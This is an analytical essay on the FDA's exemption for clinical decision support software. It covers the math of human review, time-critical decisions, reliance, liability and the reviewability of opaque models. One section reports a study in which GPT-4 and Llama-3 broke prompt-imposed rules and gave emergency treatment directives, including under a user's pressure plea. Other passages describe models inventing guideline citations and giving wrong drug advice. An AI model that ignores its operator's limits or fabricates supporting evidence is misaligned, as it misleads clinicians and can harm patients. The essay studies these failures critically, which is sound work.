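- d, the detection rate, is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches and corrects.
- f, the wrongful override rate, is the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer replaces with a wrong decision.

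After the review, the remaining errors are the wrong recommendations that the reviewer missed plus the right ones that the reviewer spoiled:

error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Review lowers the error rate only if this is less than e. Subtracting e from both sides leaves the condition ed > (1 − e)f, which is the same as:

d/f > (1 − e)/e

Suppose a doctor corrects half of the wrong recommendations and changes 2% of the right ones to wrong ones. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, then 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong. The doctor corrects 50 of these but introduces errors in 18 of the 900 that were right, which leaves 68 errors and lowers the error rate from 10% to 6.8%. If the software is wrong only 2% of the time, the same doctor corrects 10 of the 20 errors but introduces an average of 19.6 new ones among the 980 right recommendations, which raises the error rate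 from 2% to 2.96%.

| Software's error share (e) | Error after review, with d = 50% and f = 2% | d/f must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.8% | 9 |
| 5% | 4.4% | 19 |
| 2% | 2.96% | 49 |
| 1% | 2.48% | 99 |

This doctor's ratio of d to f is 25, so their review helps only when the software is wrong more than about 3.8% of the time. The more accurate the software is, the higher the ratio must be for review to help. If the software is wrong 1% of the time, a doctor who spoils 2% of right answers does more harm than good, even if they catch every error. If a doctor approves everything, d and f are both zero, and the patient is exactly as safe as with the software alone.

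Berger and colleagues used a closely related formula, which helps to explain where d and f come from. In their model, the person first forms a view, keeps it if the AI agrees, and otherwise decides whether to switch. The reviewer therefore corrects a wrong recommendation by having the right answer and keeping it, and spoils a right one by having the wrong answer and keeping it. The people in their datasets switched in 34% of disagreements when the AI was right and 20% when it was wrong. For a doctor who switches at those rates and is right 90% of the time when working alone, d is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and f is 0.1 × 0.66, or 6.6%. Review by this doctor helps only if the software is wrong more than about 8.4% of the time, so for review to help, the doctor can be only slightly less accurate than the software.

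That calculation assumes independent errors. If the same doctor is right in only 60% of the cases that the software gets wrong, and still in 90% of the rest, d falls to 48%, and the software has to be wrong more than 12% of the time before the review helps. But that doctor is also less accurate overall. A doctor who is right in 60% of the cases that the software gets wrong, but still in 90% of all cases, must make fewer mistakes in the cases that the software gets right. This doctor catches fewer of the software's errors but also spoils fewer of its right answers, so f falls along with d, and the threshold is only about 8.9%. The switching rates come from a mixture of tasks, many of them not medical, so the exact thresholds mean little.

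### Unequal harms and selective review

The formula makes some large assumptions. It counts every answer as right or wrong, although two treatments may be equally acceptable. It treats d and f as fixed, although people may pay less attention when errors are rare. It leaves out errors of omission. It also assumes that all errors are equally harmful and that the doctor reviews every case, but these two assumptions are easy to relax.

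If a missed error does more harm than a wrongful override, review is worth more. Let M be the harm from a missed error and W the harm from a wrongful override. The condition becomes:

d/f > ((1 − e)/e) × (W/M)

The doctor above needed a ratio of 49 with software that is wrong 2% of the time, and had only 25. Suppose, though, that a software error the doctor misses is five times as harmful as a mistake the doctor introduces, because the software's errors are mostly drugs to which the patient is allergic and the doctor's are mostly second-best choices. The required ratio then falls to 9.8, so the review is clearly worthwhile even though it increases the number of errors. If each mistake the doctor introduces counts as one unit of harm, the total per 1,000 recommendations falls from 100 units to about 70.

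Review can also reduce the number of errors and still increase the total harm. With software that is wrong 10% of the time, review reduces errors by about a third. But if each wrongful override does three times the harm of a missed error, the required ratio rises from 9 to 27, and review does slightly more harm than good. This could happen if the software typically errs by suggesting unnecessary follow-up visits and the doctor typically errs by cancelling necessary ones.

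When review adds more errors than it removes, reviewing fewer cases at random only reduces the harm, but reviewing the cases where the software is most often wrong can lower the error rate. Suppose the software is wrong 2% of the time, and half of its errors fall in the 10% of cases with missing data. Among 1,000 recommendations, those 100 cases contain 10 errors. A doctor who reviews only those cases corrects five errors and changes about two right answers to wrong ones, so the error rate for all 1,000 falls from 2% to about 1.7%. Reviewing everything would have raised it to almost 3%. This is a good argument for the FDA's advice to show what is missing from a patient's data, although the agency does not suggest that doctors skip the other cases.

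### The exclusion of time-critical decisions

The FDA holds that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" cannot meet the independent-review criterion, because the professional is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the recommendation. Software that detects a stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) from the patient's record and raises an alarm is therefore a device. Software that uses a radiologist's report on a head scan to indicate whether to start a particular stroke drug is also a device, as is software that indicates whether to send the patient to a major stroke centre.

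In the formula, a doctor with no time to check has a detection rate close to zero, so the patient's safety depends on the software's own error rate. The exclusion returns such software to the FDA's control rather than banning it, which makes sense if the exemption relies on the doctor's check to replace the agency's.

The FDA adds that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent, and cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper by M. L. Cummings. Evidence from pathology only partly supports this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which automation bias occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but did seem to make the consequences worse. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) reports that when participants took harmful advice, their average distance from the correct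 value was 19.4 without time pressure and 27.8 with it, while a measure of how closely they followed the AI rose from 0.58 to 0.65. The pressure was simulated and may not have been much like that of an emergency. The exclusion can be justified without the claim about bias, because a doctor who has no time to read the basis cannot review it.

The heart-failure example is harder to explain. The software uses daily heart rate, blood pressure and similar readings to predict whether a patient will need to go into hospital. The FDA classes this as support for a time-critical decision, but does not say how far ahead the software looks. There is little time to investigate a warning that the patient will probably need a bed tonight, but plenty if the warning is about next month. The agency does draw that distinction for its cardiovascular risk calculator. Faruq and Deoras confirmed that the calculator's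 24-hour version fails the fourth condition, as does software that recommends care for acute back pain after an injury.

### Urgency and workload

A doctor can also run out of time because there are too many recommendations, even if none is urgent. Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day and has 30 minutes to review the software's recommendations. If the software makes three for each patient, such as a dose change, a blood test or a referral, and each takes three minutes to review properly, reviewing all 60 would take three hours. These figures are assumptions, but other figures would seldom leave the doctor enough time either.

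The doctor could give each of the day's 60 recommendations 30 seconds, or review ten of them properly and accept the rest. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, about six of the 60 are wrong. If the doctor catches 50% of the wrong recommendations they review and rejects 2% of the correct ones, reviewing all 60 would leave about 4.1 wrong decisions a day. Reviewing ten at random would leave about 5.7, hardly better than no review. The FDA excludes only the sepsis software, even though a colleague with five minutes to consider a sepsis alarm has ten times as long as this doctor has for each routine recommendation.

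Whether a 30-second review is useless depends on how quickly detection improves with effort. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this for an AI reviewer checking drafts that each contained one wrong company figure. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three, and all of them with nine, which was enough to check every line. On those results, using one lookup on each of nine drafts catches nearly a third of the errors, while using all nine on one draft catches only a ninth. Skimming everything may therefore be better than checking a few cases thoroughly, at least for a reviewer that can guess where to look.

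The same work also gives a reason why a busy reviewer might sensibly not check at all. In the model's instructions, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. A full check took 27 minutes, so it was worth doing only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When the model could choose how much to check, it nearly always checked everything or nothing, and it switched between the two near that threshold. Doctors may not behave like this, but they have a similar incentive. The more reliable the software, the harder it is to justify spending three minutes on each recommendation, even if the developer's exemption assumes that somebody does.

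Several reasons support treating urgency differently from workload. The statutory test depends on what the developer intends the software to do, and a developer knows whether its product is for strokes but not how many patients a clinic will book. Five products from five companies might each send a manageable number of recommendations but together send far too many. A doctor can also put off a routine decision until the afternoon, but not a decision about a stroke. And if heavy workloads disqualified software, hardly any software in a typical hospital would qualify.

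These are good reasons not to make a hospital's staffing part of the definition of a device, but they do not show that the doctor has time for a review. The FDA's case against urgent software rests entirely on the doctor lacking that time. Developers also have some control over workload, because they decide how often their software makes a recommendation. They can measure how long a typical user takes to check one. The FDA already asks developers to avoid information overload within a recommendation. It could reasonably ask them to state the expected number of recommendations and the time each review takes, so that a hospital could calculate the total review time before buying.

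### What counts as time-critical

The FDA has never defined "time-critical". Covington complained that the 2026 revision, like the 2022 guidance, left the term's meaning unclear, and National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) warned that it could cover many areas of health care. The FDA's examples range from a suspected stroke to a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin dose.

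Some critics object to the exclusion itself. In 2022, the regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson attacked the FDA for adding time-critical decisions to the definition of a device (McCarty, 2022, *EBG’s Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software*). The statute doesn't mention time-critical decisions, but it does mention the professional's ability to review the basis, from which the FDA now derives the exclusion. The objection is therefore weaker than it was when the agency also relied on the third condition. According to MedTech Dive, Thompson later filed a petition for the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, asking that urgency not automatically make software a device. Some in the industry disagreed with him, and Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, was among the companies that found the 2022 guidance helpfully clear.

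At the 2022 webinar, Mark Sendak of Duke asked the FDA for a cut-off in hours or days. He suggested that a developer could train its algorithm to predict further ahead than the time a doctor needs to read the relevant literature. O'Leary replied that there was no single cut-off, because it would depend on the condition, where the patient is in the health system, and other factors. The FDA does not exclude software from the exemption merely because doctors use it in an emergency department, though O'Leary expected more of the software used there to be time-critical. The agency lists standard order sets for critical care admission among the functions that can be exempt.

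A fixed time limit would work badly. Ten minutes is enough to compare a dose with a drug label, but not to read three clinical trials. A 24-hour limit would also encourage developers to predict 25 hours ahead and change nothing else. Predicting further ahead can help, since a doctor who learns of a likely sepsis case half a day early has time to examine the patient. But if the doctor has to start treatment as soon as the warning appears, the earlier prediction adds no time for review.

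The FDA could keep this flexibility and still give developers a usable test. A decision would be time-critical if the professional must act in less time than the intended user needs to review the basis. A developer can estimate the available time from how doctors treat the condition and measure the review time by watching users do the review. Disputes over borderline products would remain, but they would be about measured times.

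## Intended reliance, actual reliance and who answers for errors

The statute also requires that it not be "the intent" that the professional rely primarily on the software's recommendations. The FDA's only explanation is that professionals should rely on their own judgment instead. Because the condition concerns the developer's intent, software could in principle meet it even if most users accept every recommendation without reading it. This gap between intended and actual reliance matters most when a patient is harmed, because the doctor who was supposed to review the recommendation is the obvious person to blame.

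### Two readings of "rely primarily"

"Primarily" ordinarily means "mainly", but nobody can measure how much a recommendation weighed in a doctor's mind. Two other readings are easier to apply:

- *The counterfactual reading.* The doctor relied primarily on the software if the decision would have been different without it.
- *The justification reading.* The doctor relied primarily on the software if the doctor could not defend the decision without citing it.

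Suppose a reminder tells a family doctor that a 56-year-old patient is overdue for breast cancer screening. The doctor had forgotten and would not have ordered the mammogram without the reminder. On the counterfactual reading, the doctor relied primarily on the software. On the justification reading, the doctor did not, because the patient's age, the date of the last mammogram and the screening guideline justify the order. The FDA lists such reminders among the functions that can be exempt, so it cannot be using the counterfactual reading. That reading would also limit the exemption to software that never changes a decision, and such software would be useless.

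A drug-interaction alert is a slightly harder case. A doctor is about to prescribe the antibiotic clarithromycin to a patient who takes simvastatin for high cholesterol. An alert warns that the combination can cause severe muscle damage, and the doctor picks another antibiotic. If the doctor never opened the drug label linked to the alert, they relied on the alert alone. But the label was one click away and could be used to defend the decision. The statute's wording is *enabling* the professional to review the basis, so it is probably enough that the label was available. If the alert came from a machine-learning model that used this patient's laboratory values, there may be no label to open, and the doctor can cite only the alert.

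The hardest case is a diagnosis outside the doctor's specialty. A patient has had attacks of abdominal pain for two years, and the software suggests acute porphyria, a rare metabolic disease that the family doctor last read about at medical school. The doctor can easily justify ordering a urine test, because the disease would explain the pain and the test is harmless. If the doctor started treatment without the test, the only reason would be that the software suggested it. The doctor would therefore be relying primarily on the software when starting treatment but not when ordering the test, although the developer wrote one label for both decisions.

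The justification reading fits the statute and the FDA's examples better, but it is easy to satisfy because people are good at finding reasons for decisions they have already made. The doctor who blamed a swollen calf on an old injury could have defended the diagnosis of pneumonia by citing the patient's breathlessness. A stricter test would be whether the doctor would have noticed if the recommendation had been wrong. A doctor who compares a patient with the three apixaban thresholds would usually notice, but one who reads the top ten of a model's 200 variables usually would not.

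### How a developer shows its intent

A developer can state its intent on the label, for example by writing that the product supports professional judgment and does not replace it. The design is also evidence of that intent. Suppose two companies sell the same apixaban rule with the same disclaimer. One shows the three thresholds and leaves the dose field empty. The other fills in 2.5 mg, puts the thresholds behind a menu and sends the order to the pharmacy after one click. Only the first design gives the doctor much reason to look at the basis of the recommendation.

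The FDA says it considers the level of automation when deciding whether software allows independent review. This should count against the one-click product, but the agency does not say how much automation is too much. Several of its examples depend instead on a statement of purpose, which a developer can write for any product. One is software that drafts a treatment plan for cognitive impairment, which "should be reviewed, revised, and finalized by an HCP" (a health care professional).

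Developers apply the test to their own products and have a commercial reason to conclude that the products pass. Even honest developers will reach different answers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a response to an FDA discussion paper, warns that without clear criteria manufacturers may characterise similar devices differently, and that abrupt category lines encourage them to base designs on the boundaries instead of the actual risk. The Chamber was criticising a proposed way of grading devices, but its warning applies at least as well to the exemption, where a small change in how a developer describes its product can exempt it from all the device requirements. The Chamber also agreed with the FDA that a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" does not make an output less directive.

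### Evidence of actual use

The FDA can consider how a manufacturer knows people are using its product, as well as what the label says. Decision-support software can record this use in detail, so a developer may know how often users accept recommendations, how many seconds they take, and how often they open the sources. Its sales material may also show what use it expects. If a developer advertises that a hospital will need fewer pharmacists to check doses, it can hardly claim to expect a careful check of each dose.

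*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (Xu, 2026) describes a hypothetical clinic whose chatbot assesses patients' suicide risk. Clinicians accept 99% of its "low-risk" results over a year, and the clinic sends a result for review only if the risk score is above a threshold. Xu argues that such a system is formally supervised by a clinician but operates almost autonomously in practice. The lack of review for low-risk results is good evidence for this. The 99% acceptance rate is weaker evidence, because careful reviewers would also accept 99% of the recommendations of software that is right 99% of the time.

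The acceptance rate does, however, put a ceiling on the detection rate. Let *a* be the share of recommendations that reviewers accept, and let *e* again be the error share and *d* the detection rate. The errors they catch cannot outnumber the recommendations they reject, so ed ≤ 1 − a, which gives:

d ≤ (1 − a)/e

If reviewers accept 99% of recommendations and 10% are wrong, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. If only 1% are wrong, the same acceptance rate is compatible with catching all of the errors or none. A developer that has validated its software has an estimate of the error rate and can get the acceptance rate from its logs. If the maximum share of errors caught is very low, the developer knows that its users are not providing the check on which the exemption depends.

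It is less clear whether this knowledge would change the product's legal status. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the intended use of ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, includes diagnosis from symptoms, because it has no real safeguards against people using it that way on a large scale. The argument has some force, because a company that profits from a use and does nothing to discourage it has more or less adopted it. But if foreseeable use were enough, search engines might count as medical devices, and a product could be exempt in a hospital where clinicians check its recommendations but not in one where they are too rushed to do so. A reasonable compromise would be to treat reliance as part of the intended use when the developer knows about it and could reduce it by changing the design. A later section discusses a case in which European courts considered how heavily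 the recipient of a score relies on it in practice.

### Language models told to stay within the exemption

Software can be used well outside its stated limits, as general-purpose language models are in medicine. Most of these models carry a disclaimer that they are not for medical advice, and the FDA does not regulate them as devices. Yet Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety, Ethics* reports that clinicians increasingly use them for clinical decisions.

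In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions could keep two models, GPT-4 and Llama-3, within the exemption. They told each model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it. The model's instructions were to only support or provide recommendations to a professional, and not to replace or direct the professional's judgment. They also explained in the prompt that a specific diagnosis or treatment directive would break these rules, especially in an emergency.

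The researchers then made three requests. They first asked for advice on preventive care, then for advice on an emergency, which was a cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), a stroke or an opioid overdose, depending on the specialty. Finally, they added a plea from a desperate user, "I am just an intern and I don't know what to do". They ran each of the five scenarios five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each request. They also repeated the whole procedure with a longer prompt that included 48 examples copied from the FDA's guidance.

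All the final answers about preventive care stayed within the rules, although Llama-3 showed a device-like answer four times under the shorter prompt before replacing it with an apology. The emergencies went differently:

| Share of responses that were device-like | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency, rules only | 100% | 52% |
| Emergency, rules and 48 examples | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, rules only | 80% | 36% |
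| Intern's plea, rules and 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The FDA's examples made no overall difference to the answers about emergencies. GPT-4 broke the rules every time even without the plea.

These were 2024 models, and the researchers tried to restrain them only with prompts. A commercial product could use separate software to block questions about emergencies before they reach the model. The two rules came from the exemption's third condition. The researchers did not ask the models to show the basis for their advice, so the experiment did not measure whether a doctor could have reviewed that basis. But it did show that a developer cannot rely on a prompt to keep a language model within its intended use. A developer that saw such results in its own tests could hardly keep claiming that it did not intend the product to direct emergency treatment.

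Breaking the rules was sometimes the better response. GPT-4 recommended adrenaline for anaphylaxis, where a vaguer answer that complied with the rules could let a real patient die. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, which is hard to accept because their own table of selected answers shows Llama-3 recommending aspirin for both anaphylaxis and an opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. An intern who doesn't know what to do is also least able to tell the good advice from the bad.

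### The dispute over the FDA's authority

Critics of the FDA's guidance disagree about whether it regulates too much or too little. The best-organised complaint that it regulates too much came from the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, which petitioned the FDA on 6 February 2023 to withdraw the 2022 guidance. The coalition's members include previously unregulated software developers, IT infrastructure makers and device manufacturers, according to FDAnews' *Coalition Challenges FDA's Clinical Decision Software Guidance*.

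*Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) reports that the coalition's argument starts from the premise that the FDA regulates products and state medical boards regulate doctors. The coalition argues that if software is transparent enough for users to reach their own conclusions without relying on it, any error they make is a matter for the state boards. It made this case to the FDA and then to Congress, and credits that effort for the wording of the exemption. In its view, if the FDA restricts transparent software because doctors might trust it too much, it is regulating medical practice, which Congress never authorised. The coalition's lawyer, Brad Thompson, said that companies now had to choose between following the guidance and following the statute, and that the petition gave legal cover to those that chose the statute.

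Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition arguing that the guidance disregarded the First Amendment's protection of free speech (BioWorld's *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*). In June 2023 the coalition was still seeking a response from the FDA and wrote to the agency's commissioner, Robert Califf (McCarty, 2023, *FDA, industry coalition still at odds over September 2022 CDS final guidance*). Other critics thought the FDA wanted too much disclosure. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* called the 2022 requirements "virtually impossible to meet" and said it was unclear how developers could tell doctors enough without revealing proprietary information.

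The FDA's guidance is not binding. It bases the agency's limits on the wording of the statute. Under this reading, a specific directive goes beyond "supporting or providing recommendations", and urgency leaves no time for an independent review. Cooley objects that the agency's only evidence on automation bias is the 2004 aeronautics paper, published before smartphones were common.

The coalition has the better argument about single recommendations, because Congress set no minimum number. The FDA has exercised enforcement discretion since January 2026 but has not changed its legal view, so the question remains open. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, a court would decide that question without deferring to the agency.

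The coalition's objection to the FDA considering automation bias at all is weaker. Congress made reliance part of the test, so evidence about how people rely on software is relevant. The coalition's own theory also applies only when users can reach a conclusion without relying on the software. If a model is too opaque for users to do this, the theory gives no reason to exempt it from FDA regulation.

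Other critics think too much software escapes examination. Martin and Peile argue that the risk to users should oblige the FDA to act on ChatGPT Health. But that is a consumer product, which the exemption for professionals does not cover, so it is better evidence of weak enforcement than of a loophole. Weissman and colleagues want regulation if hospitals or companies formally deploy language models for clinical use. They suggest the FDA may need a way to authorise "generalized" decision support, because approving one use at a time does not suit software that will answer almost any question. Mayo Clinic, like Bayesian Health, found the clarity of the 2022 guidance helpful, according to MedTech Dive. But Mayo was developing algorithms to analyse electrocardiogram signals, and those algorithms would be devices however the FDA read the other conditions.

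Neither side can settle the argument by counting injuries. Xu notes that the FDA's database of device problems has received a growing number of reports about AI-assisted decision support, but developers of exempt software have no duty to report to it.

The coalition's division between products and medical practice also becomes harder to apply as software does more of a doctor's work. In Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, some legal experts question whether the FDA has authority over generative AI devices that can perform a doctor's duties. State medical boards license people, and it is unclear who would regulate such a device if the FDA could not.

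### Liability and the learned intermediary doctrine

The coalition's division of labour also implies who is to blame for errors. In one of Xu's hypothetical cases, a language model recommends 5 mg of apixaban for a patient just like the 82-year-old who needed 2.5 mg, and invents guideline text to show that the patient does not qualify for the lower dose. A busy doctor finds the explanation convincing and approves the order, and the patient has a severe bleed. Xu writes that under current US law, the doctor bears the primary malpractice liability for failing to check the invented citation.

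The exemption does not protect the developer from lawsuits or blame, but it may make the doctor's position worse. The developer states on the label that doctors should use their own judgment, and explains in the documentation how to review a recommendation. A doctor who explains an error by saying "I trusted the software" is therefore admitting to doing what the developer warned against.

The disclosures that the FDA recommends for the exemption may also help the developer defend itself, because they could serve as its legal warnings. Under the *learned intermediary doctrine*, which US courts developed for prescription drugs, a manufacturer has a duty to warn the doctor rather than the patient directly. Xu explains the rule on the grounds that doctors have the training to apply general warnings to a particular patient, and that manufacturers once had no practical way of warning patients themselves.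 If courts extend the doctrine to decision support, a developer that tells doctors its model is untested in people over 80 has warned the right person, even if no patient ever hears about it.

Many US states have not clearly decided whether software is a "product" under product liability law. In *Himes v. Somatics* (2024), a case about a medical device, the California Supreme Court kept the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer must warn the doctor rather than the patient, but made it easier for patients to prove that a poor warning caused their injury. A patient can now do so by showing that the doctor would have passed on a better warning and that a prudent patient would then have refused the treatment, even if the doctor would still have recommended it. It is unclear how this would apply to a patient who never knew that software had suggested the dose.

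Australian law also tends to hold the clinician responsible, according to *Where Does Responsibility Lie?* (Prictor, 2022). In the paper's hypothetical case, a patient recovering from a heart attack already takes a drug that blocks both alpha and beta receptors. The software engineer wrongly assumed that the drug database also listed such drugs as ordinary beta blockers, so the software finds no beta blocker in the patient's record and recommends one. The clinician prescribes it, and the patient dies of an overdose three days later.

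Prictor thinks a court would probably find the clinician negligent. The court would consider how easily the clinician could have checked the medication record, and respected colleagues would be unlikely to testify that relying completely on software is competent practice. A negligence claim against the developer would be harder, because the patient's estate would first have to prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. Clinicians must therefore be "on guard against the very system" meant to help them.

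### Faults that a clinician cannot detect

The main objection to blaming the clinician, that some faults are impossible to see, applies more to some cases than to others. Prictor's clinician could have found the error by reading the list of medicines, and Xu's doctor could have opened the apixaban label. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* (Drabiak, 2022) describes a harder case, in which incorrect training data make an X-ray tool inaccurate. Because the tool is opaque, the doctor may not recognise an error, and the problem may become clear only after long use. X-ray software is outside the exemption, but a model that learns from written records can have the same fault, which even a very careful doctor may not find by examining one patient.

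Xu concludes that the learned intermediary doctrine does not suit opaque generative AI at all. The doctrine assumes that the doctor is well placed to evaluate the product's risks, but a developer is better able to discover that a model produces false but convincing evidence. This seems right about the model's general tendency to produce false information, but less so about the apixaban dose, which the doctor could have checked in about a minute. Dividing liability according to who could have caught the error would be fairer. A clinic that records the wrong weight should be liable for the resulting error. If software misapplies a published rule, the developer made the error and the doctor could have found it, so both might share liability. Liability for a hidden fault in a trained model should fall mainly on the developer, or on the hospital if it caused the fault by changing the model or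 its instructions.

Xu proposes something similar, with liability that rises as a system becomes more independent of meaningful human review. Where a clinician still approves each output, the developer would share liability if the output was false and potentially harmful, the software supported it with deceptive evidence, and checking it was not feasible in the circumstances. For systems that work without meaningful review, the developer would face strict liability, which does not require proof of negligence. The advantage is that a developer could not escape liability just by adding a doctor who clicks "approve". But Xu acknowledges that the proposal is untested, and the parties would probably argue in every case about whether a check was feasible.

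In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The agency received more than 500 comments, including theirs, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Their argument is persuasive for hidden faults, since a developer can run 10,000 test cases while a doctor sees one patient at a time, but less so for input errors such as a mistyped patient weight.

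The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents device manufacturers and healthcare systems, gave the developers' side in its comments. It asked the FDA to consider any human reviewer, including the reviewer's qualifications, when judging how much harm a wrong output could do. The request concerns regulation, not who should compensate patients, but it makes the doctor's review a reason to demand less of the developer, which is reasonable only to the extent that the review catches errors.

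The Chamber also wants the FDA to decide whether software is exempt before applying any new risk framework. This would limit what the provider groups can gain, because they are asking for rules about devices, and exempt software is not a device. The FDA also cannot change state malpractice law, so doctors who use exempt software would remain exposed to malpractice claims unless state courts or legislatures shifted liability to developers, or hospitals negotiated that shift in their contracts.

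## Whether an opaque model's recommendation can be reviewed

If even a careful doctor can miss a hidden fault in a trained model, perhaps nobody can review an opaque model's recommendations at all. The argument for that conclusion is short:

1. To review the basis of a recommendation, a professional needs access to what produced it.
2. An opaque model does not give that access.
3. So no professional can review the basis of an opaque model's recommendation, and software that depends on such a model cannot meet the independent-review criterion.

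Xu defends a similar view for language models. These models generate text one small piece at a time, picking each piece from a calculated set of probabilities, and Xu considers those probabilities the basis of the advice. Clinicians cannot read these probabilities as a chain of reasons. Any explanation the model gives is generated the same way, and it may cite a paper that does not exist or does not support the claim. A single confident answer also hides how uncertain the calculation was.

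The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Premise 1 is the weaker.

### Causes and justifications

Suppose a senior doctor suggests porphyria for the patient with two years of abdominal pain because a character in last night's television drama had it. The drama is a poor reason to think of porphyria, but the patient's symptoms fit, and a harmless urine test would help settle the matter. A colleague who checks the symptoms and orders the test has reviewed the suggestion properly without knowing about the drama, because the symptoms justify the suggestion regardless of what prompted it.

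A clearer example is the proof checker, a program that goes through a formal mathematical proof line by line and accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. If the checker accepts the whole proof, the theorem holds, whether the proof came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess. The reader has to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, but would gain no further assurance from inspecting the neural network.

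"Basis" can mean either the cause of a recommendation or its justification, but the statute's purpose favours justification. Congress wanted professionals to be able to review the basis so that they would not rely primarily on the software. A doctor who confirms a dose from the drug label is not relying on the software, however the software produced it, but a doctor who has a complete printout of the computation and no way to judge whether the dose is right is still relying on it. The FDA's examples of software that meets the requirement also fit this reading, since the kidney specialist checks a guideline and not the code.

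Premise 1 should therefore say that the professional needs grounds that they can check without trusting the model and that would support the recommendation no matter who made it. An opaque model can supply such grounds, even by accident. For example, a language model might recommend the right apixaban dose for a reason that is not on the drug's label. The label still justifies the dose, but a doctor has reviewed the recommendation only if they check it against the label.

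The model is still useful, because checking an idea is often much easier than thinking of it. A family doctor can order a test for porphyria in a minute but might never have thought of the disease.

### Where checkable grounds run out

A doctor may confirm every statement in a medical argument and still reach the wrong decision, because a medical argument, unlike a valid proof, can become invalid when one more fact is known.

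*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds as she lifted a suitcase, which suggests bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot does not ask. Without misreading anything she said, it favours tension headache or migraine and recommends routine follow-up.

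A company-led article about chatbots that triage patients on their own cites a test on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the patient history was cut from complete to a fifth of the information, the share of cases the model identified as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses did not get any longer. Unlike these chatbots, a doctor using a model's recommendation may have the patient in the room and can ask how the headache began. But the doctor has little reason to think of asking when the model has already given a complete argument for migraine.

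Selection can mislead in the same way. If a drug does nothing, about one trial in 40 will still favour it at the usual threshold for statistical significance, so a database of 80 trials would contain about two favourable ones. Suppose a model cites those two, quotes them accurately and links to the full reports. A reviewer would discover the problem only by searching for the other 78. The selection may be unintentional, since a search engine that matches the wording of a question may return only the favourable trials. A good guideline offers some protection, because its committee should have considered the whole literature. So does a fixed rule for choosing studies, which the FDA expects the chemotherapy tool's developer to disclose.

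Some predictions have no supporting argument apart from the model's computation. Suppose an opaque model uses 200 variables to put a patient's risk of readmission within 30 days at 23%. No guideline or trial gives that figure for this patient. A doctor can argue that the patient is frail and lives alone, but this would support 15% or 35% equally well. Only the computation connects the patient's record to 23%, and validation evidence is needed to show how often patients with that score were readmitted. If validation evidence does not count as the basis, premise 1 is true of such predictions, and the remaining question is whether any explanation can let a reviewer examine the computation.

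### How explanation methods work

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes interpretable models from explainable ones. An interpretable model uses a formula that a person can follow with reasonable effort. An explainable system keeps its opaque model and adds a second algorithm that imitates the opaque model's outputs in a simpler form. This second algorithm learns from the opaque model's predictions rather than from patient outcomes.

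*Feature attributions* list how much each input contributed to a prediction. One method makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights in that sum are the attributions. Another method, SHAP, takes its rule for dividing credit from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

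Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of a serious bleed from only two inputs, with a typical value standing in for any input that has not yet arrived:

| Inputs the model has | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| The patient's creatinine only | 14% |
| The patient's age only | 12% |
| Both | 30% |

Creatinine adds 4 percentage points to the predicted risk if it is added before age and 18 if it is added after, so its share is the average, 11. Age adds 2 points if it is added first and 16 if it is added second, so its share is 9. The screen shows a baseline of 10%, plus 11 for creatinine and 9 for age, which correctly makes 30%. The doctor then realises that the creatinine was high only because the patient was dehydrated. Without the high creatinine, the model would give 12%, because most of the extra risk came from the combination of creatinine and age, but the obvious correction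 of subtracting 11 from the total gives 19%.

Rerunning the model with a typical creatinine value would avoid this mistake, and Babic and colleagues suggest giving users that option. A rerun shows exactly how the model responds to the change, but not whether it responds correctly. With 200 inputs, there are far too many orders in which to add them, so SHAP approximates. It may also feed the model combinations of values that no real patient has. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) reports advice to leave such combinations out, because SHAP is vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

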